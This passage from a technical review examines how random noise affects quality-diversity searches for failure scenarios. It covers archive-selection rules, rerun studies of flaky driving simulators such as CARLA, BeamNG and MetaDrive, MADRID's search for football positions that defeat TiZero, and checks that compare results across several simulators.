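| 72 | 1.5 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| 63 | 0.7 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
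| 54 | 0.5 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 66 | 0.9 | Reject | Reject | Accept |

The delta rule can bring back an elite it has already replaced. After the candidate with a severity of 54 replaces the elite, another candidate with a severity of 66 and a standard deviation of 1.5 can replace it in turn. The rule would then accept the original elite again, because it is much steadier than the new one and only 6 points less severe. A weighted sum gives each entry a single score, so it cannot produce such a loop unless reruns change the estimates.

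Flageat and colleagues' published formula for the delta rule matches low-spread selection when both thresholds are too large for any candidate to reach. They describe the match as occurring when both thresholds are zero, but at zero the formula accepts any candidate with at least the elite's fitness, however erratic.

If the user can't choose an exchange rate between fitness and reproducibility in advance, the archive can keep a Pareto front in each cell. An entry is on the front if no other entry is better on one of the two measures and at least as good on the other. In the example, the cell would keep all four candidates and drop the old elite, which is less severe and less steady than the candidate with a severity of 63. The user chooses among the four after the search. Flageat and colleagues call their version MOME-X.

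### Results on six benchmark and three robot tasks

Flageat and colleagues tested five methods. Three ran each candidate 32 times and used the delta rule, the weighted sum or a Pareto front. The other two combined the delta rule or the weighted sum with archive-sampling.

Two of the six benchmark tasks had no fitness differences, so the only goal was to find the most reproducible entry for each cell. The three methods with 32 runs did as well as one that selected for reproducibility alone. The two methods based on archive-sampling found slightly less reproducible entries because they estimated the spread from fewer runs.

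In the other four benchmark tasks, a solution was a list of three numbers that directly set its fitness and two descriptor values. The amount of descriptor noise depended on the fitness, so Flageat and colleagues knew which solution best suited the stated exchange rate:

- In the linear task, noise rose steadily with fitness. The methods with 32 runs found the right balance, while those based on archive-sampling missed it.
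- In the deceptive task, solutions of intermediate fitness were noisy, and the search had to pass through them to reach better ones. Low-spread selection got stuck. The delta rule succeeded with both thresholds at zero, which fits the difference between the two rules described above.
- The last two tasks had very noisy solutions at the highest fitness values. In one, the extra fitness was too small to justify the noise under the user's exchange rate, and in the other it was large enough. All five methods chose correctly both times, whereas methods without an exchange rate stopped at the same point in both tasks.

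The robot tasks used the six-legged robot, Walker and Ant, with 16,384 runs per generation and ten repetitions. Flageat and colleagues set the thresholds to 10% or 20% of the range they had seen in preliminary tests and did not tune them.

Although the methods were designed to enforce a preference, they also often improved the ordinary corrected QD-score, which does not measure reproducibility. On Walker, all five outperformed the earlier methods (p < 0.005). On the six-legged robot, the evidence of improvement was strong only for the Pareto version (p < 0.01), and the two methods based on archive-sampling did about as well as archive-sampling alone.

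Ant was an exception for the methods with 32 runs per candidate. Controllers that walk reliably are rare in Ant, and Flageat and colleagues suggest that these methods, like ordinary fixed sampling, reject the fragile controllers that lead to reliable ones. Archive-sampling with the weighted sum beat plain archive-sampling (p < 0.001), but archive-sampling with the delta rule succeeded in only some repetitions.

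They attribute the better QD-scores to consistent entries serving as useful intermediate solutions, which a search for fitness alone discards. Another likely reason is that 32 runs locate a consistent entry more accurately than an erratic one, so fewer entries move when the archive is corrected. The experiment did not separate these explanations. It also left out ARIA, partly because of the computation it requires, and measured only the reproducibility of the descriptor.

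### Policy-gradient mutations

PGA-MAP-Elites, which served as a starting point for ARIA, also tends to find repeatable controllers, although it archives each one after a single run. It trains neural networks called critics to predict how much future reward an action will bring in a given situation. Half of its mutations are random, and the other half use policy gradients to adjust a controller towards actions that the critics predict will bring high reward.

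The critics learn from the runs of many controllers, so one lucky run influences them less than it influences an archive cell. Their training also adds small random errors to the actions, which favors actions that still work when slightly disturbed. It uses the lower of two critics' predictions to limit overestimation.

In *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022) tested the effect on four simulated walking robots whose joints started in random positions. The controllers had about 20,000 parameters, and each search used one million runs. The researchers then reran every entry 50 times and measured how much of the recorded score was lost.

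PGA-MAP-Elites lost a smaller share of its QD-score than plain MAP-Elites on three of the four robots, and a similar share on the fourth, a one-legged hopper. On the two-legged HalfCheetah, it also lost a smaller share than fixed sampling with ten runs per candidate. The fitness of its best controller fell by less than 20% on every robot, and by less than 5% on two of them.

MAP-Elites-ES had even lower QD-score losses. It estimates each mutation's direction from many neighboring controllers, as ARIA does, and runs each new controller 30 times. However, PGA-MAP-Elites had the highest corrected QD-score on all four robots, so its archives were better overall even though their recorded scores were less accurate.

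The researchers also varied the share of policy-gradient mutations. Shares of 25%, 50% and 75% gave similar results, while a search with only random mutations lost more of its score. With only policy-gradient mutations, the losses were no larger on average, but the search produced worse archives and its results varied more between repetitions. These mutations added many entries early in the search and almost none later. They probably lead the search to a region of reliable controllers, which random mutation then explores.

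Macé and colleagues, however, found that PGA-MAP-Elites still produced inconsistent controllers on their two robots unless they added the low-spread rule. The two studies used different tasks and measures, which may explain much of the disagreement. A controller whose single runs end far apart can still match its recorded fitness and descriptor on average, so its score loss is small but its spread is large.

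Policy-gradient mutations do not replace reruns either, since PGA-MAP-Elites improved when Flageat, Huber and colleagues added reruns to it. Their combination, Extract-PGA, still ranks entries by fitness alone, and the experiment did not measure whether its entries repeated their behavior more closely.

A failure search can use policy gradients only if the scenario includes an agent that acts step by step and receives a reward, such as a pedestrian or an opponent controlled by a neural network. A scenario defined by four fixed numbers has no actions for a critic to evaluate.

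### Making a failure more reliable

In the running example of 17 safe passes and three near misses, the average lies in a cell where no run ended. ARIA's improvement phase would target that cell and alter the scenario until the car reliably passed at a safe distance, which would remove the failure the tester had found.

A tester who wants a reliable near miss has to choose the cell for 0 to 0.5 metres and 8 to 9 metres per second instead. The search then tries slightly different starting points, speeds and step-out times, and runs each variant once. Variants that produce the near miss rank highest, ordered by severity. The rest rank by distance from the center of the cell, after the tester puts metres and metres per second on a common scale.

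Suppose the near miss happens when the car detects the pedestrian too late, and the detection delay is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds. If the pedestrian steps out later, the car has that much less time. When the search moves the step-out time from 2.20 to 2.32 seconds, the near-miss rate rises from 15% to about 91%, because most detection delays are now too long even though they vary as much as before.

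The result is a new scenario, so its 91% rate does not confirm the original failure, which still happens in 15% of runs when the pedestrian steps out at 2.20 seconds. The new scenario may also be more or less common in traffic, so the tester can't apply its rate to the old one. Both belong in the archive, each with its own counts and a label linking it to the other. The count for the new scenario should come from fresh runs, because the search selected it for its good results in earlier ones.

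The more reliable version is easier to debug, but it may fail for a different reason. If the search moves the step-out time too far, even a car that detects the pedestrian immediately has no time to stop. An engineer could then spend weeks on an unavoidable near miss while the late detection that caused the original one remains in the software. To find out whether the cause changed, the engineer could run a few scenarios with step-out times between the old and new ones and check when the car detected the pedestrian in each.

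## Rerun studies: how often simulators change their verdict

In the benchmark experiments, researchers added noise on purpose or started the robots in random positions. Driving simulators can give varying results even when a tester has fixed the random seeds, and two research groups have measured how often this changes the verdict of a test. Both ran each driving scenario ten times and compared the outcomes.

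### Soft and hard flakiness

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, used two definitions of flakiness. If n runs of a scenario give the fitness values f₁ to fₙ, its soft flakiness is their spread:

SF = max(f₁, …, fₙ) − min(f₁, …, fₙ).

A scenario is hard flaky if it passes in some runs and fails in others. For example, if the test fails when a car comes within half a metre of a pedestrian, a scenario with closest distances of 1.2 metres in one run and 1.9 in another has a soft flakiness of 0.7 metres, but it is not hard flaky because both runs pass. Soft flakiness grows with the number of runs. With normally distributed noise, the expected spread is 1.1 standard deviations for two runs, 3.1 for ten and 5.0 for 100.

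Amini and colleagues tested five combinations of simulator, driving system and scenario. Three used CARLA, one with its built-in autopilot, one with Pylot (a system that combines several neural networks with a conventional controller) and one with Transfuser (a single network that drives directly from sensor data). The other two used BeamNG, a simulator derived from a driving game, with its built-in driver. In one, the car drove through a town with traffic, and in the other it was alone on a single-lane road.

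The four town setups used four measures: how well the car kept its lane, its closest distance to other vehicles, its closest distance to static objects, and how far from its destination it stopped. The single-lane setup used only the first. Coming within half a metre of a vehicle or static object counted as a collision. Each range in the table runs from the least affected measure to the most affected.

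| Setup | Random tests | Noticeable soft flakiness | Hard flakiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 4–65% | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | 4–23% | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 100 | 4–98% | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, town | 1,000 | 46–68% | 23–74% |
| BeamNG, single lane | 1,000 | 13% | 1% |

The paper's introduction gives a range of 4% to 68% for soft flakiness, but its results section gives 4% to 98%. The narrower range fits the data only if Transfuser is left out. The maximum of 74% for hard flakiness is correct and refers to BeamNG's distance to other vehicles.

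The soft flakiness figures are hard to compare between setups because the threshold differs. Amini and colleagues counted a spread as noticeable if it exceeded 5% of the largest spread for the same setup and measure. Transfuser's distance to the destination never varied by more than 0.08 on the study's scale, so a spread of just over 0.004 was enough. By this rule, 98% of the Transfuser tests were soft flaky, though none changed its verdict. With CARLA's autopilot, the spread on the same measure had to exceed 0.1.

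Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky tests in CARLA, with ten runs of each. In one test, the streets disappeared and left the car in the air. In 11 others, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning or driving onto the pavement. In the remaining 28, the driving looked ordinary but the outcome varied, such as when a car hit another vehicle in some runs but not in others. Discarding only the runs that look broken would therefore leave most of the flakiness.

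### What reruns did to a random search

Amini and colleagues also compared two versions of random search, which generates tests at random and records the best result so far. One version ran each test once, and the other ran each test ten times and kept the run closest to failure. They ran 20 searches of 50 tests with each version, for 1,000 tests per version.

The version with ten runs found significantly more extreme fitness values on every measure in all three setups. This is expected, because the worst of ten runs is usually worse than a single run. With Pylot, collisions with another vehicle occurred in 66 tests, up from 19, and lane violations occurred in 12, up from 0.

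However, this version used ten times as many simulations. At a rate of 19 per 1,000, running 10,000 different tests once each would have found about 190 tests with a collision. A tester who wants as many failing scenarios as possible would do better to run new tests than to repeat old ones. Reruns are useful for measuring how often each failure happens.

The Pylot figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the collisions recurred. Of the 66 tests that failed at least once in ten runs, 64 were hard flaky and the other two failed every time. If the 19 failures from single runs included those two, the other 17 came from the 64 flaky tests, which suggests that flaky tests failed in about 27% of runs on average. Tests that were hard flaky for collisions made up only 6% of all tests but 97% of those that ever failed. The 97% matters more in a failure search, because the search's archive consists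 largely of tests that have failed.

The published counts for the other two setups are hard to reconcile. With CARLA's autopilot, the search with ten runs found 645 tests with vehicle collisions, and the single-run search found none. But only 66 of the 1,000 tests were hard flaky on this measure. The other 579 tests with collisions would have to fail on every run, so single runs should have found them.

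With BeamNG in town, the ten-run search found 744 tests with vehicle collisions, and the number of hard flaky tests was also 744. Each of these tests must therefore have passed at least once in its ten runs, so an average single run could find no more than 90% of them, or about 670. The single-run search found 712, which is more than that limit. It is still safe to conclude that reruns reveal more failures per test, but only the Pylot counts give a credible estimate of how many more.

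### Predicting which tests are flaky

A tester could save simulations by rerunning only the tests that are likely to vary. The simplest way to find them is to run each test twice and see whether the results differ noticeably. Amini and colleagues ran each test ten times to identify the soft flaky ones. Two runs caught only 37% of these with CARLA's autopilot, 44% with Pylot and 71% with BeamNG. Five runs caught 75%, 77% and 93%, respectively.

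They then trained classifiers to predict soft flakiness from a test's parameters and the fitness values from one run. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tests that are flaky) with recall (the share of flaky tests that are flagged).

| Setup | Classifier, one run | Simple check, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| CARLA, Pylot | 0.82 | 0.61 |
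| BeamNG, town | 0.96 | 0.83 |

These scores should be compared with those of a rule that flags every test, because most tests in two of the setups were flaky on at least one measure. Such a rule would score at least 0.78 for CARLA's autopilot and 0.81 for BeamNG. The classifier's reported 0.85 for the autopilot is therefore less impressive than it seems alone, although its published precision and recall would give 0.91. For Pylot, the rule would score no more than 0.59, so the classifier clearly learned something.

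In another experiment, the search used classifiers to decide after each run whether to run the test again. It needed 4,420 simulations with CARLA's autopilot, 3,631 with Pylot and 4,396 with BeamNG, compared with 10,000 for running every test ten times. The fitness values it found were less extreme than those from ten runs but more extreme than those from one. When the simple check replaced the classifiers, the search needed 5,323, 7,391 and 4,153 simulations respectively, and found less extreme values on eight of the 12 combinations of setup and measure.

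The savings do not include training, which used the ten runs of 1,000 tests in each setup. Amini and colleagues warn that a classifier may not work for another simulator or driving system, so a tester might have to repeat this work for each combination. The method makes most sense for a team that tests the same system many times. The scenarios in an archive of failures also differ from those in a random sample, so the classifier's accuracy on them would need a separate check.

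### CARLA and MetaDrive

*Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) compared repeated runs in CARLA and in MetaDrive, a simpler driving simulator. Osikowicz and colleagues extended the work in 2026. In CARLA they used versions of TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser, and in MetaDrive they used a small neural network that comes with the simulator.

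They counted each type of violation in every run, such as collisions with vehicles or red lights ignored, and called a scenario flaky if any count changed over ten runs. This differs from hard flakiness because a scenario in which the car hits one vehicle in five runs and two in the other five is flaky, even though the car fails every time. The share of scenarios that switch between pass and fail may therefore be lower than the published rates.

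| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA version | 0.9.10.1 | 0.9.15 |
| CARLA scenarios | 128 segments of longer routes | 220 short routes with one dangerous event each |
| Types of violation in CARLA | 8 | 12 |
| Flaky in CARLA | 40 (31.3%) | 96 (43.6%) |
| Three or more different results in ten runs | 12 | 46 |
| Flaky in MetaDrive | 0 of 200 | 3 of 1,000 |

The simulator version, the driving system and the scenarios all changed between the studies, so the higher rate in 2026 does not show that CARLA became less reliable. The later study also counted failures to keep up with surrounding traffic, which varied more than any other violation. Because a change in any one count makes a scenario flaky, adding a type of violation can raise the rate but not lower it. Osikowicz and colleagues did not report how many scenarios would remain flaky without this violation.

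In one scenario from the 2025 study, TransFuser++ meets a red car at a four-way junction. In some runs it crosses safely, and in others the two cars block each other or collide. In a fourth version, TransFuser++ is first stuck, then tries to push through and hits both the red car and a motorcyclist. An archive that separated blockages from collisions could store this same scenario in several places.

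In another scenario, the car drove through a street barrier in every run because of a software bug, but CARLA reported anywhere from zero to five collisions. Osikowicz and colleagues suspected the collision sensor, which could report several collisions in a single frame. CARLA 0.9.15 also has a known problem with collision detection, so some of the flakiness in 2026 may come from how the simulator counts collisions rather than how the car drives.

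### Causes and settings

In 2026, Osikowicz and colleagues compared the sensor data and driving commands at each step of two runs of the same scenario to find where they first differed. All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three sets of sensor data. In MetaDrive, only 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged, 58 of them in the first or second set. In nine scenarios, the first difference was in the driving network's commands.

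These results show when the difference appears, which suggests that it comes from the way the simulator sets up a scenario, but they do not identify which part of the program causes it. A difference in the recorded data also need not change the verdict, since 124 of the CARLA scenarios had the same violations in all ten runs.

They also measured similarity by giving each pair of observations or commands a score up to 1 and multiplying the scores together. In CARLA, the average product fell below 10% after 12 simulated seconds, while in MetaDrive it was still 95.4% after 120 seconds. The low CARLA figure can result from small differences, because 12 seconds contain 240 steps and 480 scores, and an average score of 0.995 would reduce the product to about 10%.

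Amini and colleagues did not identify root causes either. Their driving networks gave the same output for the same input, so they suspected the simulator and its connection to the driving system. Camera images may arrive at slightly different times, and both CARLA and BeamNG add random noise to each image.

The study measured the rates in its table after taking the usual precautions. It ran both simulators in synchronous mode, and in CARLA it also fixed the traffic seed, the traffic lights and the type of each vehicle.

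The clearest fix is to re-initialize the simulator before each scenario. In 2025, Osikowicz and colleagues found that MetaDrive did not reset properly when they ran several scenarios in sequence. After they explicitly re-initialized it before each one, every vehicle followed exactly the same path in all ten runs. The same fix is worth trying in other simulators, although neither group tested it in CARLA. Keeping the computer lightly loaded should also help, because Chance and colleagues saw a wider spread under heavy load.

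Osikowicz and colleagues recommend using the latest release of the simulator, running any determinism tests that come with it, and running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment. At five minutes per run, the scenario runs take 25 hours. They did not measure whether following this advice reduces flakiness.

### Why the rates differ so much

The simulator only partly explains how often verdicts change. With the same built-in driver, BeamNG had a hard flaky rate of 67% for lane keeping in town and 1% on the single-lane road, so the difference probably comes mainly from the town's intersections and traffic. Amini and colleagues concluded that CARLA is less flaky than BeamNG, but the two simulators used different built-in drivers. Osikowicz and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in the comparison between CARLA and MetaDrive.

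The driving system also seems to matter. In CARLA, 40% of tests were hard flaky for lane keeping with Transfuser, compared with 1% with Pylot. Amini and colleagues suggest that Pylot's conventional controller smooths out small errors from its neural networks, while a single network may react to tiny changes in an image. They did not test this explanation.

The failure threshold determines which variations change the verdict. Suppose a car's closest distance to a pedestrian averages 60 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 10. If the threshold is 50 centimetres, the car fails in about 16% of runs, and ten runs have an 82% chance of including both a pass and a failure. If the car drives the same way but the threshold is 30 centimetres, that chance is about 1%.

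In the BeamNG tests, small variations often changed the verdict when a result was close to the threshold. In town, 538 tests had a spread in vehicle distance of at most 5% of the largest spread, but only 256 of the 1,000 tests kept the same verdict. Small variations therefore changed the verdict in at least 282 tests.

Testers sometimes choose the threshold for convenience. Birchler, Kehrer and colleagues (2024) published 32,580 BeamNG test runs in *SensoDat*. They set the limit for leaving the lane so that passes and failures would be fairly balanced, and 39% of the runs failed. Setting the limit this way may also put many tests close to the boundary.

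The number of runs matters too. If a scenario fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs include both a pass and a failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Failure probability | 2 runs | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 10% | 40% | 99% |
| 30% | 42% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Ten runs per scenario reveal a change of verdict in nearly all scenarios that fail about half the time, but miss it in most of those that fail in 5% of runs or fewer. The published rates of verdict change would therefore probably rise with more runs. A change is just as easy to miss in a scenario that fails in 95% of runs, because a rare pass is as unlikely to appear in ten runs as an equally rare failure.

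The formula also assumes that one run does not affect the next. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) reports running each test 10,000 times per software release. It warns that runs on a shared computer cluster may not be independent, because caches warm up and other jobs compete for the processors. MetaDrive's reset problem shows that one scenario can also affect the next in driving simulators.

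### Robots and drones

The same kinds of variation occur in robot simulations. Valle and colleagues tested a simulated rover whose neural network controller can take a different time to respond in each run. They list this as a possible cause of varying outcomes, along with causes also found in driving simulators, such as message delays. Birchler and colleagues mention that simulated drones can behave differently between runs. Neither group gives a rate that can be compared with those for driving scenarios.

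### From changed verdicts to changed cells

None of the driving studies measured how often a behavior descriptor crosses a cell boundary on rerun. A flaky rate cannot substitute for that figure, because either the verdict or the cell can change without the other.

The soft flakiness results give a lower bound on how often reruns would land in different archive cells for one descriptor, the closest distance to another vehicle. With CARLA's autopilot, this measure had a range of 2 on the study's scale. If an archive divided that range into ten equal cells, each would be 0.2 wide. In 23% of the tests, the ten results spanned more than 0.7, so the extremes were at least three cells apart. The same calculation for Pylot gives 2%. Both figures leave out smaller shifts, which can also cross a cell boundary.

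This bound applies to the most extreme of ten runs, whereas MAP-Elites files a scenario based on a single run. Engebraaten and colleagues came closer to measuring misfiling when they reran the drone swarm controllers in their archive and refiled them. For driving, Amini and colleagues published their raw data, so other researchers could choose a grid and calculate the misfiling rate without new simulations.

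## Published failure searches: how they handled noise

A failure search produces a list of scenarios in which an agent did badly. The list's usefulness depends on where the descriptor came from, how many runs were used to score each scenario, and whether anyone reran the failures afterwards. Researchers have handled these choices very differently.

### Football positions that defeat TiZero

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) searches for starting positions from which TiZero, a strong football program, makes mistakes. TiZero trained for 45 days to play Google Research Football, a simulated eleven-a-side game. It controls ten players, and the game controls the goalkeepers. The search method, MADRID, builds on a variant of MAP-Elites.

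A scenario consists of the starting coordinates of 20 players and the ball. Play stops at the first goal or after 128 steps, while a full game lasts 3,000. The archive divides the field into 160 cells by the ball's starting position. Its third axis is the reference policy, another program that plays from the same position for comparison. The 51 reference policies are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three bots that come with the game, so the archive has 160 × 51 = 8,160 cells.

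The fitness is TiZero's regret, which measures how much better the reference policy does from the same position:

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

V is 1 if the first-named team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there is no goal. Regret therefore ranges from −2 to 2. It reaches 1 if the reference policy scores where TiZero can't, or if neither side scores in the reference match but TiZero concedes when it plays itself.

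Samvelyan and colleagues left the game's random elements switched on, so the same shot may go in or miss. To allow for this, they averaged the regret over four repetitions, each with one match for the reference policy and one for TiZero. If the matches are independent, the standard error of that average is

√((variance of first result + variance of second result) / 4).

A result of −1, 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 1, reached when each side scores in half the matches, so the standard error can be as large as √(2/4), or about 0.7. It is 0.58 if all three results are equally likely in both matches. It is only 0.23 if the reference policy scores in 70% of its matches and the rest are goalless, as are all of TiZero's matches against itself.

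The ball's starting position and the reference policy are both inputs, so noise can't put an entry in the wrong cell. The recorded regret can still be too high, because each cell keeps the highest of many noisy estimates. The search ran for 5,000 iterations per reference policy, so even at one new position per iteration, each cell received an average of about 31 positions.

Four repetitions remove some lucky results. Suppose the reference policy scores from a position in 20% of matches, and TiZero never scores or concedes against itself. After 31 such positions with one match each, the cell would almost certainly record a regret of 1. With four repetitions per position, the chance is about 5%.

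More moderate overrating remains. Samvelyan and colleagues report that reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time across the archive. If every position tried in a cell had a true scoring rate of 25%, the highest of 31 averages would be about 73%. They also found that a weaker policy did better than TiZero in around 90% of the archived positions. If both policies were equally good, each scoring 10% of the time from every position and never conceding, about 24% of positions would have a positive regret by chance, and practically every cell would contain at least one such position.

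These are unfavorable cases, since the positions certainly differ in difficulty and the search moves towards the harder ones. Comparing MADRID with the study's two baselines gives some idea of how much the search itself contributed. One baseline tested random positions and kept no archive, and its average regret was slightly below zero. The other also tested random positions but kept the best one in each cell, so it benefited from luck in the same way as MADRID. MADRID's lead over the second baseline is therefore the better evidence that it found harder positions, although mutation can add to the luck by producing near copies.

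The highest regret highlighted in the paper is 1.75. To reach this average over four repetitions, seven of the eight matches must have had the worst result for TiZero, and the other must have ended without a goal. A much less reliable failure could also reach this average by chance. If each match had the worst result half the time and no goal otherwise, the true regret would be 1, but the measured average would still be 1.75 or more in 3.5% of cases. Among 20 such positions, there is about a 51% chance that at least one would reach 1.75.

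The paper does not mention rerunning archived positions. Its error bars show the variation between three complete searches, so they would not reveal the problem if all three overrated their entries by a similar amount.

Rerunning each of the 8,160 archived entries 20 times would have taken 326,400 matches. The search itself used at least 40,000 matches for each of the 51 reference policies, or about two million in total, so the reruns would have added at most 16% to the number of matches in one search. They would also have reduced the largest possible standard error from 0.7 to about 0.3.

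The most convincing results are probably the patterns of play. Samvelyan and colleagues watched the entries with the highest recorded regret and describe 11 kinds of mistake, including passes to players who are clearly offside, shots at TiZero's own goal, and defenders who fail to tackle a slow opponent. They attribute the last to TiZero's constant sprinting. A mistake that appears from many starting positions is good evidence of a weakness, even if nobody knows how often it recurs from any one position. Because they selected entries by regret, however, the videos do not show how common each mistake is in the archive.

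### Human noise as part of the scenario

Fontaine and Nikolaidis avoided random results by making the simulated person's errors part of the scenario. The search sets this noise before the run by shifting each of the five waypoints sideways by up to 5 centimetres. A replay therefore contains the same errors, so one run per scenario was enough to record the outcome.

The descriptor for human variation combines the five shifts into one number, so the archive does not show how often the robot would fail with a person at a given level of noise. Shifts of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4 centimetres, where the person steers consistently to one side, give a variation of 8.9 centimetres. So do shifts of 4, −4, 4, −4 and 4, where the person weaves. If the bottles are equally far apart, the two scenarios compete for the same cell, which keeps the one that delays the robot longer. A failure at 8.9 centimetres therefore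 means that the robot failed for at least one pattern of that size. To estimate how often it would fail, a tester would have to draw new patterns with the same variation.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed scenarios from different regions of the archive to find out why the robot failed. In one scenario, the person's errors led the robot to the wrong bottle. In another, the person steered almost perfectly, but one bottle stood close behind the other and the robot stopped at the first. They traced both failures to a cost function that drops near an object, which makes the robot overestimate the probability that the object is the person's goal. When they removed this drop, the robot reached the correct bottle both times. This test was more informative than another identical replay, which could only have confirmed that the simulation was deterministic.

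They also found that the robot would come free if the person pushed the joystick all the way. The simulated person pushed more gently near each waypoint, so how long the robot stayed stuck depended partly on the user model. They reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm with joystick input, which shows that the failures can happen outside the simulator, but a few chosen demonstrations are not enough to estimate a recurrence rate.

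Nikolaidis later called for several trials per scenario when robots or people act randomly. Running these trials is slow, so his scenario-generation framework trains a neural network to predict a scenario's fitness and descriptor from its parameters. The search fills a temporary archive using these predictions. It then simulates a sample of the entries, adds the measured results to the final archive, retrains the network and starts again with an empty temporary archive.

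A single lucky run should have little effect on the network's predictions, as with the critics in PGA-MAP-Elites. The search will still favor scenarios that the network overrates, but the simulations expose many of these errors. A lucky simulation can still enter the final archive, because the archive stores simulated results. Using predictions early in the search, when most entries will soon be replaced, leaves more simulation runs for repeated trials of the entries that survive.

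### Agreement between two simulators

Another approach is to check whether a failure also happens in a second simulator. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called digital siblings to test software that keeps a car in its lane. The method runs one search in each of two general-purpose simulators. Each search produces a feature map, a grid that sorts the test roads by characteristics such as curvature and number of turns. The method then runs the roads from each search in the other simulator and merges the two maps, giving priority to failures that both simulators produce.

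Biagiola and colleagues compared the merged map with a digital twin, a simulation built to match a particular vehicle. The two simulators together predicted failures in the digital twin better than either did alone. But each search used results from only one simulator as it ran, so much of the search could go into refining roads that failed only in that simulator.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, compared simulators during the search. Their method, MultiSim, runs every road in two simulators and measures the car's largest distance from the center of the lane in each. It looks for roads where this distance is large in both simulators and differs little between them, and whose shape is unlike those of earlier roads. A distance above 2.2 metres counts as a failure.

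They tested three lane-keeping systems on pairs of simulators chosen from BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. After each search, they sorted the failures into a feature map by the road's curvature and number of turns, which are both inputs, and picked up to three from each cell with a failure. They ran each of these roads five times in the third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if the car left its lane all five times.

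On average, 70% of MultiSim's selected failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator. The rate depended heavily on the choice of simulators. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2, a network that steers from camera images, but only 25% for TCP, which also uses the planned route. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80%.

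The comparison with single-simulator searches is not quite even, because failures from those searches had to recur in both of the other simulators (ten runs in total), while MultiSim's had to recur in only one (five runs). A failure that happens 90% of the time in every simulator has a 59% chance of passing five runs and a 35% chance of passing ten, so part of the gap between 47% and 70% could come from the number of reruns. Failures from MultiSim and digital siblings had to pass the same test, and the two methods differ by only five percentage points. MultiSim also found more valid failures than digital siblings in many of the comparisons, up to 3.4 times as many on average.

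Single-simulator searches generally found more failures in total than searches using pairs of simulators. For DAVE-2, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair. Pairs also took longer to find a first valid failure for DAVE-2, using 35% to 56% of the budget compared with 22% to 26% for single simulators. For TCP, pairs were faster, using 31% to 41% compared with 59% to 80%. Searching in one simulator and checking the results in others can therefore work well if the tester has time for the checks.

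Sorokin and colleagues report that validating more than 6,000 failing tests took a little over 25 hours, about 2% of the roughly 1,395 hours spent on all the searches.

### Why agreement and repetition test different things

Repeating a scenario in one simulator shows how much its results vary there, but it can't reveal an error that the simulator makes every time. If the simulated tires have too little grip, the car may leave a curved road in 100 runs out of 100, a reproducible failure that may never happen with realistic tires. A second simulator with a different tire model can expose such an error. In one example from the MultiSim study, which used a road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

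When a failure occurs in two simulators, it is less likely to be a simulation artifact if the simulators have little in common. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so a failure in both could come from an assumption they share. BeamNG also simulates how the car's parts bend, so a failure in both BeamNG and Donkey is usually stronger evidence than one in both Udacity and Donkey.

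One run in each simulator, however, does not measure how often a failure recurs. If a scenario fails 30% of the time in both simulators, single runs disagree 42% of the time, as often as two runs in the same simulator would. Both runs fail only 9% of the time. A search for failures that occur in both simulators would often attribute this one to a problem with one of them. Telling noise from a real difference between the simulators takes several runs in each.

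MultiSim's final check combines the two tests by repeating each failure five times in a third simulator. A failure is valid only if it occurs in all five runs. One that occurs 80% of the time in that simulator has a 33% chance of meeting this threshold, and one that occurs half the time has a 3% chance. The check is useful for finding dependable failures, but it removes nearly all the intermittent ones. Testers also need to look at the individual runs to see why a failure was rejected, because it is marked invalid whether it was absent from one run or all five.

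Before the searches, Sorokin and colleagues drove each system ten times on 16 ordinary roads in every simulator. The car never failed, and its largest distance from the center varied by less than 0.7 metres, which they considered minimal. But on a road where the car comes close to the limit of 2.2 metres, a shift of half a metre could change whether the run counts as a failure.

### When a cheap and a detailed simulator disagree

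Requiring simulators to agree can also discard real failures, especially if one simulator leaves out the part of the system that fails. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) combined a fast, simplified simulator with a slower, more detailed one. The simplified simulator gives the driving system the exact position of every obstacle. In the detailed one, the system may have to detect a pedestrian with a simulated lidar, and can miss the pedestrian.

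The study first ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator. The simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and in 62.3% for the other, FrenetiX. Most of this agreement was on passes, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators. If that share applies to each driving system, only about 7% of the Autoware Mini scenarios that failed in at least one simulator failed in both, compared with about 4% for FrenetiX. A rule that kept only shared failures would have discarded nearly all the failures found.

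The study is less clear about which simulator was responsible. According to the main text, most disagreements were failures that appeared only in the detailed simulator, but the precision and recall figures in a footnote imply that more failures appeared only in the simplified one. Both kinds occurred. When the researchers reran a sample of emergency-braking scenarios that had passed in the simplified simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one.

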